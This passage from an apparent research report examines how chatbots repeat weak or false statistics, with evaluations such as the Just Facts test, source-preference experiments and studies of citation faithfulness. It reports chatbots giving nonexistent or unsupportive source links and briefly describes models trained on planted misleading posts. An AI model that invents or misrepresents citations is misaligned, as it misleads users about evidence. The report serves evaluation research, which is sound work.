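Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining will produce some errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Their main example is facts that follow no pattern and appear only once, such as some people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. This argument fits weakly sourced figures less well. A zombie statistic appears thousands of times, and the model learns it well. The theorem also assumes training text without errors,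 so it does not apply. Kalai and colleagues discuss false text separately, under the heading "Garbage in, Garbage out", but don't analyze it formally.

The incentive to guess can still affect what a model does with a weak figure. Suppose a model has learned both the 70% claim and the objections to it, and a test asks what share of the world's poor are women. If the test writer trusted the UN report, the answer key will be 70%, and the model gets no extra marks for mentioning the objections. But if the test writer knew the figure's history, the expected answer might be that no reliable figure exists, and the same one-or-nothing marking would reward the model for explaining that. "Nobody knows" is a claim about the evidence that can be right or wrong, so a marker who treats it as a refusal to answer, like "I don't know", will penalise the best available answer.

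Deducting points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would not solve this. If a model is told to answer only when it is more than 75% confident, their formula deducts three points for a wrong answer (the paper misprints this as two). At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is −0.6, so the model should decline. But a model that has learned the 70% figure from 950 flat statements and 50 objections might be 95% confident in it. Its expected score for answering would then be 0.8, so it would answer.

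## Do chatbots repeat weak or false figures when asked?

Training experiments show how a model could come to repeat a weak figure, but they used research models and planted text. The closest direct test of paid chatbots comes from Just Facts, an American group that publishes research on public policy. In August 2026, it asked ChatGPT Plus 5.5, Gemini Pro 3.1, SuperGrok 4.3 and Claude Pro Opus 4.7 100 multiple-choice questions each. James Agresti, the group's president, reports in *Artificial Ignorance*, published by Issues & Insights, that 74 of the chatbots' 400 answers were false.

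### The Just Facts test

Each question targeted a false claim popular with one political side. One asked whether government spending per college student had gone up or down. Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have said it has fallen, but they counted only state and local money. With federal money included, it has risen by 31% since 2000 after inflation. Another question asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, as President Trump has claimed. In 2020 it ranked fifth among 36 developed countries.

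The table shows how often the chatbots answered correctly on each side's falsehoods, and what share of their sources Just Facts judged real and valid.

| | Correct on falsehoods from the left | Correct on falsehoods from the right | Valid sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus 5.5 | 75% | 94% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 76% | 91% | 49% |
| SuperGrok 4.3 | 84% | 73% | 32% |
| Claude Pro Opus 4.7 | 81% | 91% | 44% |

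Only ChatGPT's difference between left and right was statistically significant. Even that is weak evidence, because with four comparisons the probability of finding at least one significant difference by chance could be as high as one in five. The percentages fit a test with 67 questions on left-wing falsehoods and 33 on right-wing ones. Grok's 73% would then mean nine mistakes on the right-wing questions, and with three fewer it would have scored about the same on both sets.

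The questions on left-wing falsehoods may also have been harder. That could explain why three of the chatbots did worse on them, but not why Grok did better than all three on those questions and much worse than all three on the other questions. So the chatbots probably differ politically from one another, although the test cannot show which of them, if any, is neutral.

Guessing could account for many of the 74 errors, so a wrong answer does not prove that a chatbot had learned the falsehood. If every question had two options, chatbots that guessed on 37% of the questions and answered the rest correctly would get 18.5% wrong on average. Some questions had three options, so guessing on a smaller share would produce the same error rate.

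The sources were less reliable than the answers. Just Facts asked for the web addresses behind the answers and received 419. Of these, 104 led to pages that did not exist, and 86 of those had left no trace in Google or the Internet Archive. Another 77 pages did not answer the question, 18 were about something else, 15 contradicted the chatbot's answer and 13 contained claims that Just Facts considered false. Only the remaining 192 sources, or 46%, were valid, although about 82% of the answers were correct. Many correct answers therefore came with a bad reference, and a user who followed the link might have rejected a true statement.

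Some of this may be due to how Just Facts ran the test. Its staff uploaded all the questions in one Excel file. Gemini could not read the file and answered questions that were not in it until the staff gave it the list another way. Someone who asks one question at a time might get better references. On the other hand, many of the questions and their answers were already on the Just Facts website, which both Grok and Claude cited, so some of the correct answers may have come from there.

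### How good is the answer key?

Media Bias Fact Check, a site that rates publishers, places the group Just Facts right of centre and calls its factual reporting mixed. AllSides rates the group as centre, with low or initial confidence. Media Bias Fact Check says the group's facts are usually well sourced and objects mainly to which ones it chooses. For example, the group's page on guns states that Americans use them defensively more than a million times a year, a claim that relies on surveys at the high end of the disputed estimates.

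Just Facts wrote down its method before starting, revised it after comments from three academics, and published every question and answer. Anyone can therefore examine the answer key, and two of its entries show how much depends on wording.

One question was about the share of US households with children in which at least one child goes hungry because of poverty "on an average day". The options were less than 1%, about 5% and about 10%. All four chatbots chose less than 1%, which matches the answer key. Just Facts puts the share at 0.19%, citing the US Department of Agriculture, and says politicians and news outlets have vastly overstated child hunger.

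The number is so small partly because it describes a single day. If 2% of households with children have a child who goes hungry at some point in the year, for 35 days on average, then the share on an average day is 2% × 35/365, or 0.19%. The department's best-known measure, food insecurity, is much broader. It covers households that at some time in the year could not be sure of affording enough food, which in a typical year includes well over a tenth of American households with children.

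Both numbers can be right, but either can mislead. A politician who describes food insecurity as hunger exaggerates the problem, and someone who answers a general question about hungry children with "0.19%" plays it down. The chatbots showed they could understand a precise question, but their answers don't show how they would respond to someone who just asked how many American children go hungry.

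The other question was whether more people died in the vaccine groups or the placebo groups of the main Pfizer and Moderna trials. The answer key lists "about the same". Claude chose the vaccine groups, which Just Facts counted as a falsehood from the right. Yet Agresti writes that the death rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant because only about 0.1% of each group died. Claude's answer was a poor guide to whether the vaccines were safe, but it was right about which rate was higher. The question therefore doesn't meet Agresti's own standard, which was that no informed person could honestly deny the answer.

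### Official figures that nobody disputes

Economic growth rates avoid most of this argument, since they have a known publisher and no political side has its own version. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), tested whether ChatGPT could supply them. They asked for a table of growth rates from 2018 to 2025 for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The blog Conversable Economist gives the results for the 25 prompts, though not the version of ChatGPT:

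| How the researchers asked | Prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the report uploaded | 5 | 14% |

A complete table would contain 56 growth rates. The percentages must refer to single entries or rows, because marking five whole tables right or wrong could not produce a score of 14%. Accuracy was, surprisingly, lowest when ChatGPT had the report, but all five of those attempts were in one conversation, where a single misreading could carry over from one table to the next. The test is too small to show that uploading a report makes answers worse.

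Tebrake and colleagues call such answers "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect". The IMF has an interest in saying so, because it has built its own tool for fetching official statistics. But a separate British test found the same problem. In June 2025 two data scientists, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, asked several chatbots and search tools how much UK GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973. They describe the results in the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), which mostly names products, not model versions. These are some of the answers:

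| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS (official figure) | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Llama without web access, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |

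Copilot got all four numbers right on its second attempt. ChatGPT refused to answer when asked again. Claude found the right sources but gave no figures. Google's search summary put first-quarter growth at 9.6%, though Google's Gemini had the correct number.

ONS had revised its figures for the first two quarters at some point between 2018 and 2025, and two of its web pages still showed different numbers. In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis blamed most of the errors on search software that retrieved old pages with outdated figures. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been official numbers from an earlier year. When he and Furness returned to the question in September 2025, Google's search tool and Gemini had begun to give matching answers.

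Chatbots make mistakes even when they only have to say which group ranks highest or lowest on a statistic. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on this, using 19 statistics on American society, including poverty, crime, voter turnout and life expectancy. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 90B, WizardLM-2 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. They answered 84% to 97% of the questions about men and women correctly, but only 40% to 55% of those about race.

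The race questions had four options and the gender questions only two, which explains part of the gap. GPT-4o scored 55% on race, the highest of any model, and 96% on gender. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know, it knew about 39% of the race answers and 91% of the gender answers, so a large gap remains. Huang and colleagues suggest that organisations define racial groups in different ways. Crime data pose a further difficulty because records of offenders reflect whom the police identify as well as who commits offences.

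Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic about the models available in 2025. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, they compared models' answers with ten American datasets, including surveys on health, drug use and income and the FBI's arrest statistics, and found that the models performed poorly overall. But some of their questions asked about an individual rather than for a statistic, such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana. The researchers put questions like this to a closed model many times and compared the share of "yes" answers with the survey result. If 20% of 16-year-olds had used marijuana, a model that gave the most likely answer, "no", every time would score badly even if it could state the 20% figure correctly. The test is more relevant to people who use models to simulate a population than to people who want a figure for a debate.

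### A wrong number or a faithful copy?

A model without a search tool has to guess at quarterly growth for 1973 because few web pages give the number, but it may repeat the 70% poverty figure because it has learned that figure well. A low score on growth rates therefore does not mean that a chatbot will often repeat zombie statistics.

Researchers can often tell these failures apart by asking the same question repeatedly in new conversations, because guesses vary. In the British test, Llama was run four times without web access and gave growth in the last quarter of 1973 as 0.6%, −0.9%, 3.6% and 2.8%. A weak or false figure that the model has learned well should come back nearly unchanged, but so should a correct one, and researchers can tell those two apart only by tracing the figure to its origin.

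*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) includes an example of an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as search, faithfully copying a claim from its source. The agent looked up Wikipedia's article on domestic violence and answered that, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), one in three women are subject to domestic violence at some point in their lives. WHO's figure also includes sexual violence by people other than partners. For violence by partners alone, the share is about one in four women who have ever had a partner, as *Same violence, different answer* (2026) explains. A marker who checked only that the number and the organisation matched would mark the agent's answer as correct.

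Graders can also mark an answer wrong when it merely follows another source. In February 2026, researchers at Stanford University asked chatbots what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. One chatbot answered 10%, after finding an English-language industry site that gave the widely circulated figure of 10% to 12%. The researchers marked this wrong because their questions tested whether chatbots could find what the BBC had reported. We can't say which figure is closer to the truth without knowing how the BBC and the industry site each got theirs.

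### When the question contains the mistake

People often put a weak figure into the question itself, for example by asking why 70% of the world's poor are women. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, suggests that chatbots are most likely to fail on such questions. The researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC stories in six regional services and put them to GPT-5, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 3. The best three chatbots answered more than 93% of these questions correctly.

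The researchers then changed one detail in some of the questions about the United States and Canada, such as who had made a statement, so that each altered question assumed something false. According to *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the four leading models in this part of the study scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70%, Gemini 3 Pro 55%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 46% and GPT-5 19%.

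Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises and Claude 78%, but both often chose a wrong answer anyway. Grok flagged only 59% but gave the most correct answers, because its searches often found the true facts. Searching would help less with a false statistic that is widely repeated. A search about a news event can find an accurate report, but a search about women and world poverty may return more pages that repeat the 70% figure.

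These results come from multiple-choice questions in which the false detail was chosen to be subtle. When the researchers let chatbots answer ordinary questions in their own words, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower, so the multiple-choice format probably overstates their accuracy. The Just Facts results may be too favourable for the same reason, since a list of options shows the chatbot which answers are possible.

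A user's opinion can have a similar effect to a false premise. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether popular claims about psychology were true. The models generally accepted the most myths when the question began "I truly believe" and the fewest when it began "I'm very sceptical of". Just Facts asked neutral questions from accounts with no history, so its results leave out this effect. The effect matters in politics because people usually ask about figures they already like or dislike.

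### Do chatbots accept more myths than people do?

A chatbot that makes many mistakes could still improve public debate if people make more of them. Two studies compared models with human respondents and reached opposite conclusions.

In *When Machines Get It Wrong*, Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) gave 18 myths and 10 facts about autism to 178 people in Spain and to the versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini available in May 2025. They report an error rate of 36.2% for the people and an average of 44.8% for the models, ranging from 41.6% for GPT-4 to 48.7% for Gemini.

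The human error rate of 36.2% does not match the study's own tables. In those tables, 15.2% of respondents agreed that autistic people have no empathy, and 87% correctly agreed that routines can help autistic people feel safe. Averaging the errors across all the statements gives about 24%. The average share of people who agreed with a statement, true or false, is about 37%. The published "error rate" may therefore be mostly a rate of agreement, which would count agreeing with a true statement as a mistake.

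If the researchers calculated the models' rates in the same way, those rates are unreliable too. Taken literally, 44.8% would mean that three leading models did little better than chance on simple statements about a well-documented condition. The human sample was also unusually well informed. Almost nine in ten participants had a university education, and about a fifth had a close relationship with an autistic person. The study is poor evidence that chatbots spread more myths than the public does.

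Koopman and Zuccon found that four language models accepted fewer myths about psychology than people did. When asked neutrally about 50 myths, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 17B each accepted 8%, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. Two groups of people in an earlier study had accepted 51% and 63%. The myths include the often-repeated false statistic that we use only 10% of our brains, and claims that affect policy, such as that most mentally ill people are violent.

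This comparison favours the models in two ways. Every statement on the list is supposed to be false, so a chatbot that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. The myths also come from a book that debunks them, so, as with TruthfulQA, a good score is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle more obscure figures.

Tests with political rumours also had mixed results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions about recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, did surprisingly well, though some of the AI summaries above search results deserved more caution.

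The charity Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months of a 2026 trial of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Most of the errors concerned fake or mislabelled pictures and videos. Full Fact did not give the total number of answers, so we can't calculate an error rate. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers, and said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when its staff tried them.

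### The test that nobody has published

No published study appears to have asked chatbots about a set of violence statistics or known zombie statistics and checked the answers against the figures' origins. Research on chatbots and partner violence has mostly looked at the advice they give. *Same violence, different answer* examines how models respond to women whose partners monitor or control them, and describes other work on safety warnings and privacy. This research doesn't show what figures a chatbot would give a legislator's assistant who asked how common such violence is.

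A direct test could begin with 40 weak figures that researchers have already traced. Some should support left-wing arguments, such as the claim that women own 1% of the world's property, and others right-wing arguments, such as the British claim about four generations of families without a job. The list should include outdated numbers, like two women killed by partners each week, and misdescribed ones, like the 183 arsonists. The test would also need an equal number of sound, correctly described figures, because otherwise a chatbot could do well by doubting everything. Contested statistics, such as the number of defensive gun uses, would need separate marking, since a good answer gives more than one value.

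The researchers should ask about each figure neutrally, then ask a question that assumes it is true, and then request a briefing on the subject without mentioning the figure. The bushfire experiment shows why the briefing matters. In seven of nine public briefings, the Qwen3.5 models trained on the misleading posts stated that there had been arrests for arson, while the models trained on corrected or neutral text never did.

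Asking only for the number can also hide an error. Tian and Rizoiu asked the same models how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. As training continued, the number of replies giving the false figure of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but none of the fully trained models gave the correct number, 24. The researchers also checked whether each reply fell on the right side of two thresholds, 50 and 100, as an official might when deciding how to respond. The number of wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Models trained on neutral text got 68 wrong, so the posts accounted for only some of the errors.

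Markers would need to record separately whether an answer states the weak figure as fact, describes what it measures, explains where it came from and offers something better. They should accept "no reliable figure exists" when that is true. People with different politics should agree on the answer key beforehand, because of the problems with the Just Facts questions on hunger and vaccines. The researchers should test the same chatbot products the public uses, and record the version, the date and whether the chatbot searched the web.

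Asking each question ten times would show whether a chatbot gives the same figure consistently, but it would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few figures. If a chatbot repeated 12 of 40 weak figures, its repetition rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This margin assumes that the 40 are a random sample of weak figures, but in practice most would be famous ones, which models are probably less likely to repeat.

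## What happens when a weak figure reaches a model through search or a document?

A chatbot that searches the web for the share of the world's poor who are women may find charity pages and a UN report that give 70%, and a World Bank page that gives about half. The model then has to turn these into one answer. Experiments from 2026 suggest that its answer will depend strongly on how a source presents its number and how often the number appears, and less on whether the evidence is sound.

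### Do models check a source's statistics?

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Amazon researchers Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models detect impossible statistics when combining several sources. They ran more than a million trials, mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. In each trial, the model read a workplace chat containing four estimates of the same quantity and then gave its own estimate. The quantity was the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's population with a disease.

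The four estimates came from a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst. In the simplest version, the analyst gave only a number. In others, the analyst also described a sensible method, with or without statistics. For example, the analyst might say that 75% of customers stayed, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. Another version kept the method but narrowed the interval to 74.97% to 75.03%, which would require about eight million accounts. The remaining versions used technical jargon that did not fit the task.

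Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

The index measures how far the model's estimate moves from the other sources' average (0) to the analyst's figure (1). In one trial, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that this seemed "unrealistically precise", but still gave the analyst significant weight and estimated 52% to 55%. At the top of that range, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82.

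When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a bare number or jargon had little influence. A sensible method had much more, and valid statistics increased that influence further. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.56, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.52.

The models could often find these flaws when Pradhan and Goley showed them only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review. The next table compares how often they found the flaws with the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence in the chats, averaged over all patterns of agreement. An equal share would be 25%.

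| | Found the flaw in the claim alone | Share with method only | Share with valid statistics | Share with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Customers, Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Customers, GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 20% | 61% | 69% | 76% |

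The results behind the 74% average differed greatly by topic. On customers, where the flaw is easy to see, these three models gave the impossible statistics almost no extra credit, though Haiku, Qwen3 and OLMo still gave them some. On disease, the analyst gained more influence by claiming a correlation of 0.97, which is higher than such noisy data allow, than by claiming a realistic 0.71. Opus and Sonnet nearly always recognised that flaw when they saw the claim alone, so they had the knowledge but did not use it. The advertising chats are weaker evidence of this, because the models found the flaw at most 23% of the time even when they saw the claim alone.

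The models' reasoning shows a similar pattern. The five models with visible reasoning questioned the impossible statistics in 12% to 29% of trials about customers and in no more than about 6% of trials on the other topics. When they questioned the customer figures, they still endorsed the analyst about half the time or more. Opus called one interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the same estimate as "the most methodologically rigorous".

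Disclosing conflicts of interest had little effect. When the analyst was presented alone, it changed the index by about 0.06, compared with 0.45 for describing a method with valid statistics. This is a poor test of how models treat campaign groups, though, because the disclosures were hints, such as a remark that the analyst had used the same model when first proposing the deal.

### Does it help to tell the model to check?

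Reviewing one claim differs from reading a chat in two ways, since there is less to read and the request is to look for errors. Pradhan and Goley therefore added instructions to the chats. Asking the models to think critically had almost no effect. A stronger instruction listed the kinds of flaw to look for, including intervals too narrow for the sample and correlations too high for the data. It changed the index as follows:

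| | Valid statistics, before | Valid statistics, after | Impossible statistics, before | Impossible statistics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

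After such instructions, the first three models lost far more trust in the impossible statistics than in the valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that the instructions produce "blanket skepticism" is too strong for those models. But Sonnet also made much less use of good evidence, and the two open models, OLMo and Qwen3, trusted both kinds of statistic more. An ordinary user would also not know which flaws to list.

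The researchers then examined the internal activity of Qwen3 and OLMo. When these models read a claim alone, a simple classifier trained on one topic could usually tell valid from impossible statistics on another. When they read the full chat, the classifier did little better than chance. However, a classifier trained and tested only on the customer chats was almost perfectly accurate for OLMo. OLMo still held information about that flaw, but not in a form that carried over to other topics.

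Weakly sourced figures rarely come with an impossible confidence interval, so these results do not show how often a model would accept such a figure. They do suggest that describing a method can make a page more influential, and that a model may not check whether the method could have produced the number.

### Does the type of source matter more than repetition?

In Pradhan and Goley's chats, each source gave its estimate once, but the same figure may appear on hundreds of web pages. Schuster and colleagues studied how repetition affects 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave each model two tables about a fictional person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not rely on facts from their training.

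The researchers compared the probability of each answer with and without source labels. For example, a model might give one date a 50% chance when neither table had a label, and a 60% chance when the labels attributed that date to a government agency and the other date to a social media user. The labels would then have raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both types of institution to both types of individual. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

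Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users and gave the users' version extra support in three ways:

| How the users' version appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that named two users | 6.2 points |

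A repeated value adds evidence only when it comes from a second user who found it independently, but the models responded mainly to the repeated text. In both settings with two tables, all 13 models ended up preferring the social media version. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore their original preference for the government source.

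The models were also unlikely to decline to answer, even though nothing in the tables showed which value was right. When the researchers offered the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability of less than 5%.

The experiment measured the probabilities of short answers, without step-by-step reasoning, and all the models were older than the chatbots in use in December 2026. A newer model that reasons about its sources might handle repetition better. Still, the bias appeared in models ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

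### Can training reduce the effect of repetition?

Schuster and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to discount repetition. They kept the original model as a "teacher" and trained a copy, the "student", on 1,500 pairs of conflicting tables. Each training example had a plain version and a version with one table repeated. The student's penalty was:

penalty = 0.2 × *D*(plain) + 0.8 × *D*(repeated)

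*D*(plain) measures how far the student's answer to the plain version is from the teacher's. *D*(repeated) measures how far the student's answer to the repeated version is from the teacher's answer to the plain one. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the teacher gives the government's value a 70% chance in the plain version. If repeating the rival table lowers the student's probability to 40%, *D*(repeated) is about 0.18, but if the probability falls only to 68%, *D*(repeated) is about 0.001. Training therefore pushes the student to answer as though it had seen each table once. The first term helps preserve the student's original preferences.

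Training the model worked well when combined with an instruction to consider credibility. Repeating a table without a source shifted the original model's preference away from a government source by 45.9 points, but shifted the trained model's by only 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%. The trained model also kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source over an unattributed one. Its training had included only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the benefit extended to new types of source.

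Schuster and colleagues repeated identical tables, which is the main weakness of their study when applied to weakly sourced figures. Charities usually reword a statistic and add their own examples, and the researchers did not test whether the training would work on such copies. A model that learned to ignore repeated text could still treat 20 reworded pages as 20 separate sources.

### When many pages copy one figure

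Suppose a search on women and poverty returns the 1995 UN report, six charity pages that repeat its 70% figure, and one article explaining why the figure cannot be right. Schuster's results suggest that a model would favour 70%, both because the figure is repeated and because it carries the UN's name. But the charity pages may all have copied the same report, as in the citation chains described earlier.

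Pages that repeat a figure are weaker evidence for it if they copied it from one another. Suppose a writer who checks a figure is twice as likely to print it if it is true as if it is false. If six writers each checked it independently and printed it, their pages together would multiply the odds that it is true by 2⁶, or 64. If five of them copied it from the sixth without checking it, all six pages together would only double the odds.

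In Pradhan and Goley's study, a lone analyst with a sensible method and valid statistics moved the six models a little over halfway on average, against three sources that gave their numbers with little explanation. An article that explains its reasoning might therefore outweigh several pages that only repeat a figure. But nobody has tested seven pages against one, and a page that defended the 70% figure with a plausible method would have the same advantage.

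Chatbots can also create new copies of a weak figure. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes an audit in which detection software labelled about 16% of 19,154 web pages as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate. But if one chatbot writes a page containing a weak figure and another later finds that page, the figure has gained a source without any new research.

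### Do cited pages support the sentences they follow?

A link should let readers check an answer for themselves. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three things they need to know, which are whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the purpose. The article describes SourceCheckup, a test of medical answers, which found that working links did not guarantee that the cited pages fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents. (In the Just Facts test, fewer than half of the web addresses were valid in the first place.)

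Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested this on 303 questions, which they put to nine AI search and research tools. Of these questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. The other 135 were research questions from specialists in fields such as meteorology and medicine. GPT-5 broke the answers into statements and judged whether each source supported them. These are the results for six of the tools in August 2025:

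| Tool | Statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5, web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat, deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The same company's model did far better in its slower research mode than in ordinary search, so you can learn little about one mode by testing the other. The individual percentages are less certain. In a check of 100 judgements, the automated judge agreed only moderately with people. Perplexity's two results also look contradictory, since any statement with a supporting citation should count as supported. Both could be right because the first column excludes statements that did not address the question, and these made up more than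 three-quarters of Perplexity's text.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found fewer failures. It collected ten models' answers to questions about subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% did not faithfully reflect the cited page, usually because the page did not contain the claim. Another check found that 27.1% of citations relied on an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

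The models that chose the most suitable sources did not represent them most accurately. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable source for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented the page in 42.3%. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a reader would have had to open the links to tell the answers apart. Anthropic's models cited a US National Institutes of Health page that supported their answers. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed.

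*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a milder result for the summaries above Google's search results, where about 11% of claims were not consistent with the cited pages. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. The Google study compared each claim with all the pages cited in the summary, while Seo and colleagues compared each citation with its own page. If a sentence has two links and only one supports it, the claim counts as supported under the first method, but one of its two citations fails under the second. The Google study is more useful for judging whether an answer has support, and the Seo study is more useful for judging whether a reader who clicks a link will find that support.

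A link to a government page can make an invented detail look official, which is a simple form of laundering. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI tools that write investment reports, includes an example. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the regulator's page it cited gives the closing date as 3 November.

A link to the 1995 UN report for the 70% figure would pass every check in these studies, although the report has no data behind the claim. Missing evidence of this kind is the most important problem with zombie statistics, and finding it requires tracing the figure past the cited page, as the LaunderBench test does.

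### Did Wikipedia improve an answer about domestic violence?

Retrieval can change an answer's emphasis as well as its figures. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* includes two answers that Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, gave when asked whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence.

Without a search tool, the model answered that it depends on the type of abuse and how researchers collect the data. It concluded that most victims are women but people should not overlook male victims. It also attributed percentages for severe violence and psychological aggression to a 2020 round of the CDC survey. With access to Wikipedia, it gave the answer mentioned earlier, with WHO's one-in-three figure, and added that women are "overwhelmingly the victims" and tend to suffer more severe violence.

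The researchers call the second answer "statistically supported" but present it as an example of bias, since it could reinforce a stereotype. Their scoring system gave low marks to answers that agreed with a stereotype, and across similar questions the model's average score fell from 3.90 to 2.85 out of 5 when it used Wikipedia. This scoring system is a poor way to judge answers about statistics, because a true statement about a difference between men and women can lose marks.

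The survey evidence partly supports the second answer. In the CDC's 2010 results, given earlier, women were only somewhat more likely than men to have ever experienced partner violence, but nearly three times as likely to have experienced it with fear, injury or another effect. The agency's latest single-year totals would make women about 70% of victims. The claim about severity is therefore sound, but "overwhelmingly" is too strong when it isn't clear what it refers to.

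The second answer's figure of one in three is too high for violence by partners alone, as explained earlier. The first answer's 30% is also too high, judging by WHO's current estimate.

The first answer explains the issue better because it makes clear that the comparison depends on what researchers measure. But its American percentages need checking before anyone quotes them. It gave no link, and the agency's name and the decimal places make the numbers look more reliable than anything in the answer justifies. The second answer was at least based on a page that a reader could open. One pair of answers from such a small model can't show whether Wikipedia generally improves or worsens answers on this subject.

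### How often do chatbots repeat planted claims?

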